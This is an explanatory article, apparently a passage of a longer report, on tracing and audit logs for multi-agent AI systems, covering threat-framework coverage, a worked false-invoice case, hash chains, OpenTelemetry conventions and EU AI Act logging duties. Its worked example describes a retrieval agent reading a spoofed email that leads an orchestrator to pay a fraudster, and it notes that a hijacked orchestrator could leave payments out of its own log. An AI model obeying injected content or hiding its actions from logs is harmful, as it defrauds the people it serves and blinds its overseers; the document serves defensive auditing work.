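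To find the threats, the researchers gave a generative AI model a detailed technical description of agent systems and had it propose dangers that a single AI model would not face. It produced about 1,700 candidates. A certified specialist in agent systems reviewed them, and the researchers organised the risks into 193 main items in nine categories. They scored every framework on every item, using a three-point scale, and set an average of 2 as the minimum they expected.

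The worst-covered category was non-determinism (an agent may act differently when given the same task again), which averaged 1.231 across the 16 frameworks. Data leakage was next, at 1.340. These figures fit a scale from 1 to 3, on which a framework that did not address a threat would still get 1 point. If so, non-determinism received about 12% of the points available above the minimum, and data leakage 17%.

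The framework with the best overall coverage, at 65.3%, came from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. On the same reading, that score corresponds to an average of 1.96 out of 3, just below the researchers' own minimum. A framework that covered nothing would have scored 33%. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office did best for developing and operating agents, while OWASP's did best for designing them. Five of the threats had no coverage in any framework.

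The exact scores are less reliable than the broad finding that coverage is thin, because one specialist did the initial review and some of the threats overlap. Several, for instance, describe approval screens that hide what a tool will do. Others are distinct and easy to overlook. For example, if a system automatically approves any request that nobody answers within two hours, an attacker can submit one on a Friday evening and have it approved before staff return on Monday.

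Non-determinism also means that the original record has to contain enough to explain an outcome, because a rerun may not reproduce it.

### One payment, event by event

Suppose a company wants to know why its agents paid a false invoice. Maria, who works in accounts, asked an orchestrator to pay a printing firm. The orchestrator called a retrieval agent to get the firm's bank details. The retrieval agent found an email in which an outsider posing as the firm gave a new account number, and the orchestrator sent the money there.

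A useful trace of this task would contain at least four events:

| Field | 1. Maria makes the request | 2. Orchestrator delegates the search | 3. Retrieval agent reads the email | 4. Orchestrator calls the payment tool | Question the field answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:00:00 | 09:00:03 | 09:00:05 | 09:00:11 | When did this happen, and in what order? |
| Trace identifier | T-481 | T-481 | T-481 | T-481 | Which entries belong to this task? |
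| Parent event | none | 1 | 2 | 1 | Which step started this one? |
| Human identity | Maria | Maria | Maria | Maria | For whom was the agent working? |
| Agent identity | none | orchestrator 2 | retrieval agent 5 | orchestrator 2 | Which agent acted? |
| Model version | none | model A, version 12 | model B, version 7 | model A, version 12 | Which model chose this step? |
| Source of content read | Maria's own words | event 1 | email 8812, from outside | events 1 and 3 | Where could a false value or instruction have come from? |
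| Tool arguments | none | find the printer's bank details | search mailbox for the printer's account | pay £4,800 to the account ending 3391 | What exactly did the agent ask for? |
| Permission decision | allowed: accounts staff | allowed: may delegate searches | allowed: Maria may read this mailbox | allowed: payment under £5,000 | Which rule let this happen? |
| Credential identifier | session 55 | token 101 | token 102 | token 103 | Which credential might we need to revoke? |

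The investigator can start from the payment system's log, which shows that token 103 made the payment. That identifies event 4, whose sources include event 3, and event 3 records the email. A search for other traces in which an agent read email 8812 would then show whether the thief received any more payments. The permission decisions show that every access check worked as designed, so the company needs a new rule, such as requiring approval for the first payment to any new account.

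The source field links the payment in event 4 to the email. The parent identifiers lead only to Maria's request, because the orchestrator made the payment while working on it. The source field is the hardest one to fill in. CaMeL and FIDES already track sources. With an ordinary agent, nobody can reliably tell which text influenced a decision, so the entry should list everything that was in the prompt.

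The credential identifier is a label for the token that nobody can log in with. The token itself must never enter the log. The trace should also include the result of each tool call and any refused requests, which may be the first sign of an attack. Software outside the agent should write the entries. If the payment gateway records event 4, for example, a hijacked orchestrator can't leave it out.

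Saving the full prompt at every step would take a lot of storage because each prompt repeats the earlier text. If a task has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the saved prompts total 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens. Saving each new piece of text once takes 100,000 tokens, plus a short list for each prompt of the pieces it contains.

### What a hash chain proves

An attacker who gets into the log might edit event 3 so that the email appears to come from the real printer. A *hash chain* can reveal such changes. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, and in practice nobody can find a different text that produces it. In the chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

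h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

h₄ = H(h₃, entry 4)

If someone changes entry 3, it no longer matches h₃. Recalculating h₃ makes h₄ wrong, and the same happens at every later entry. Removing an entry from the middle or changing the order also breaks the chain.

But an attacker who controls the whole log can recalculate all the later hashes, and the chain will look intact. The company therefore has to copy the latest hash regularly to a place the attacker can't alter. If it saves h₄ elsewhere at 09:05, any later change to the four entries will produce a different h₄. The saved copy also reveals if an attacker has deleted the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. Entries written since the last copy aren't protected, so copying the hash every minute is safer than once a day.

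A matching hash proves that the entries and their order have not changed since the company saved the hash. It doesn't prove that the entries were true or that the software logged everything. If the software recorded the wrong sender for email 8812, the chain would preserve the error. Copilot's audit log could have had a valid hash chain in 2025, and the file accesses would still have been missing.

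Finding omissions requires a second record from another system. If the bank processed 212 payments in a month and the company's traces contain only 211, a payment is missing from the traces. The six agencies advise comparing independent sources, which can help reveal such omissions. They also recommend cryptographic checks on messages and task definitions, but do not mention hash chains for logs.

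### A common format for traces

A trace is much easier to assemble if every agent and tool records events in the same format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes such a format. Its basic unit is the *span*, a timed record of one operation that carries the identifiers of its trace and its parent span. A working group formed in April 2024 has been adding conventions for language models and agents, as Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains.

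Previously, when an agent used a tool through MCP, the agent and the MCP server produced separate traces with nothing to connect them. Under the newer conventions, the server's span appears beneath the agent's call, as long as both sides pass on the trace identifier.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers calls to agents, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers searches and tool calls. Together they provide some of the fields in Maria's trace:

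| Field | In OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|
| Time, trace and parent | in every span |
| Agent identity and version | yes, where available |
| Model version | yes, both the model requested and the one that answered |
| Source of content read | the data source, where applicable; individual documents only if the organisation turns this on |
| Tool arguments and results | only if the organisation turns this on |
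| Human identity, permission decision, credential identifier | no dedicated fields among those for agents and tools |

With the default settings, Maria's trace would therefore show that the retrieval agent searched the mailbox and that the orchestrator called the payment tool, but not which email the agent read or which account received the money.

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* links the missing fields to the format's intended readers. A developer fixing a failed task needs to know which version of the software ran, while an auditor needs to know who authorised the task and within what limits. An organisation can add its own fields for the authorisation and limits. It should also check whether its monitoring software keeps only a sample of the spans, because a sample is enough to measure speed but not to explain a particular payment.

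The conventions still had "Development" status in May 2026, with no public date for a stable version, so field names may change. But Greptime, which sells a database for this kind of data, considers them reasonable to build on because the core concepts have settled. A company that adopts them now should record which version each log uses, or it may have trouble searching old and new entries together.

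### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require logging for high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists product safety laws under which other systems can also count as high-risk, such as AI in certain medical devices. An agent that scores CVs would therefore need logging, but one that only drafts replies to customers probably would not.

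Three articles contain the main logging duties:

- **Article 12:** A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system in use.
- **Article 19:** Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.
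- **Article 26:** Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have the same six-month minimum under the European Commission's *Article 26*.

The EU has postponed these duties. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). All three articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for that article.

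Under the European Union's amended text, systems on the market or in use by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A company that introduces a recruitment agent in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to meet these requirements, although agents usually change often.

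The Act mostly doesn't specify what logs must contain. Article 12 sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those fields include the times of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* advises deriving the necessary data from the risk assessment and the system's purpose. Article 12 also doesn't mention tamper evidence.

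*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls, as is usual, will not be enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is the paper's interpretation of the law, but it is right about the practical problem. If Maria had approved the payment, an investigator would need to know what the approval screen had shown her. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26, which may settle some of these questions.

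Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the company's control. When several suppliers run parts of a multi-agent system, each may hold a different part of the trace, so the company needs a contractual right to obtain the rest. It also has to check retention periods, because Microsoft's 180 days for logs of other companies' AI applications is slightly less than six months.

### Complete logs and privacy

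A log that can be used to explain a payment may also contain customers' emails, medical details and passwords. Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act allow data protection law to override the six-month minimum for keeping logs. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act* describes six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. EU data protection law allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it, so this baseline does not give them general permission to keep everything for years.

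OpenTelemetry advises against recording prompts and answers by default. It recommends that production systems with sensitive data store the text separately and put only a reference to it in the trace. Different people can then have access to each part. A security analyst could see that an agent read email 8812, when, and under which rule, but would need a second person's approval to open the email. The store should also log each opening so that investigators' access can be reviewed.

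The two parts can also have different retention periods. A company might keep the list of events for two years and the text for six months, if both periods are justified. Deleting the text doesn't break a hash chain if the chain covers a hash of each text instead of the text itself. But someone could still identify a short, predictable text, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility. Adding a long random value to each text before hashing prevents this, provided the company deletes that value along with the text.

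Software should remove passwords and keys before it writes a log entry, because copies soon spread to backups and other monitoring tools. But redacting too much can destroy evidence. If a filter replaces every bank account number with the same label, nobody can see from the log that two false invoices listed the same account. Giving each number its own code preserves the connection, and the company can restrict access more tightly to the table that links codes to numbers. Shortening long messages is also risky, because an injection may be in the part that the software cuts off.

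The company needs a way to suspend log deletion when it suspects an attack, however short the normal retention period is. Salesloft first warned its customers almost five months after the intrusion began. If logs expired after six months, investigators would have had about five weeks from that warning to save the earliest entries.
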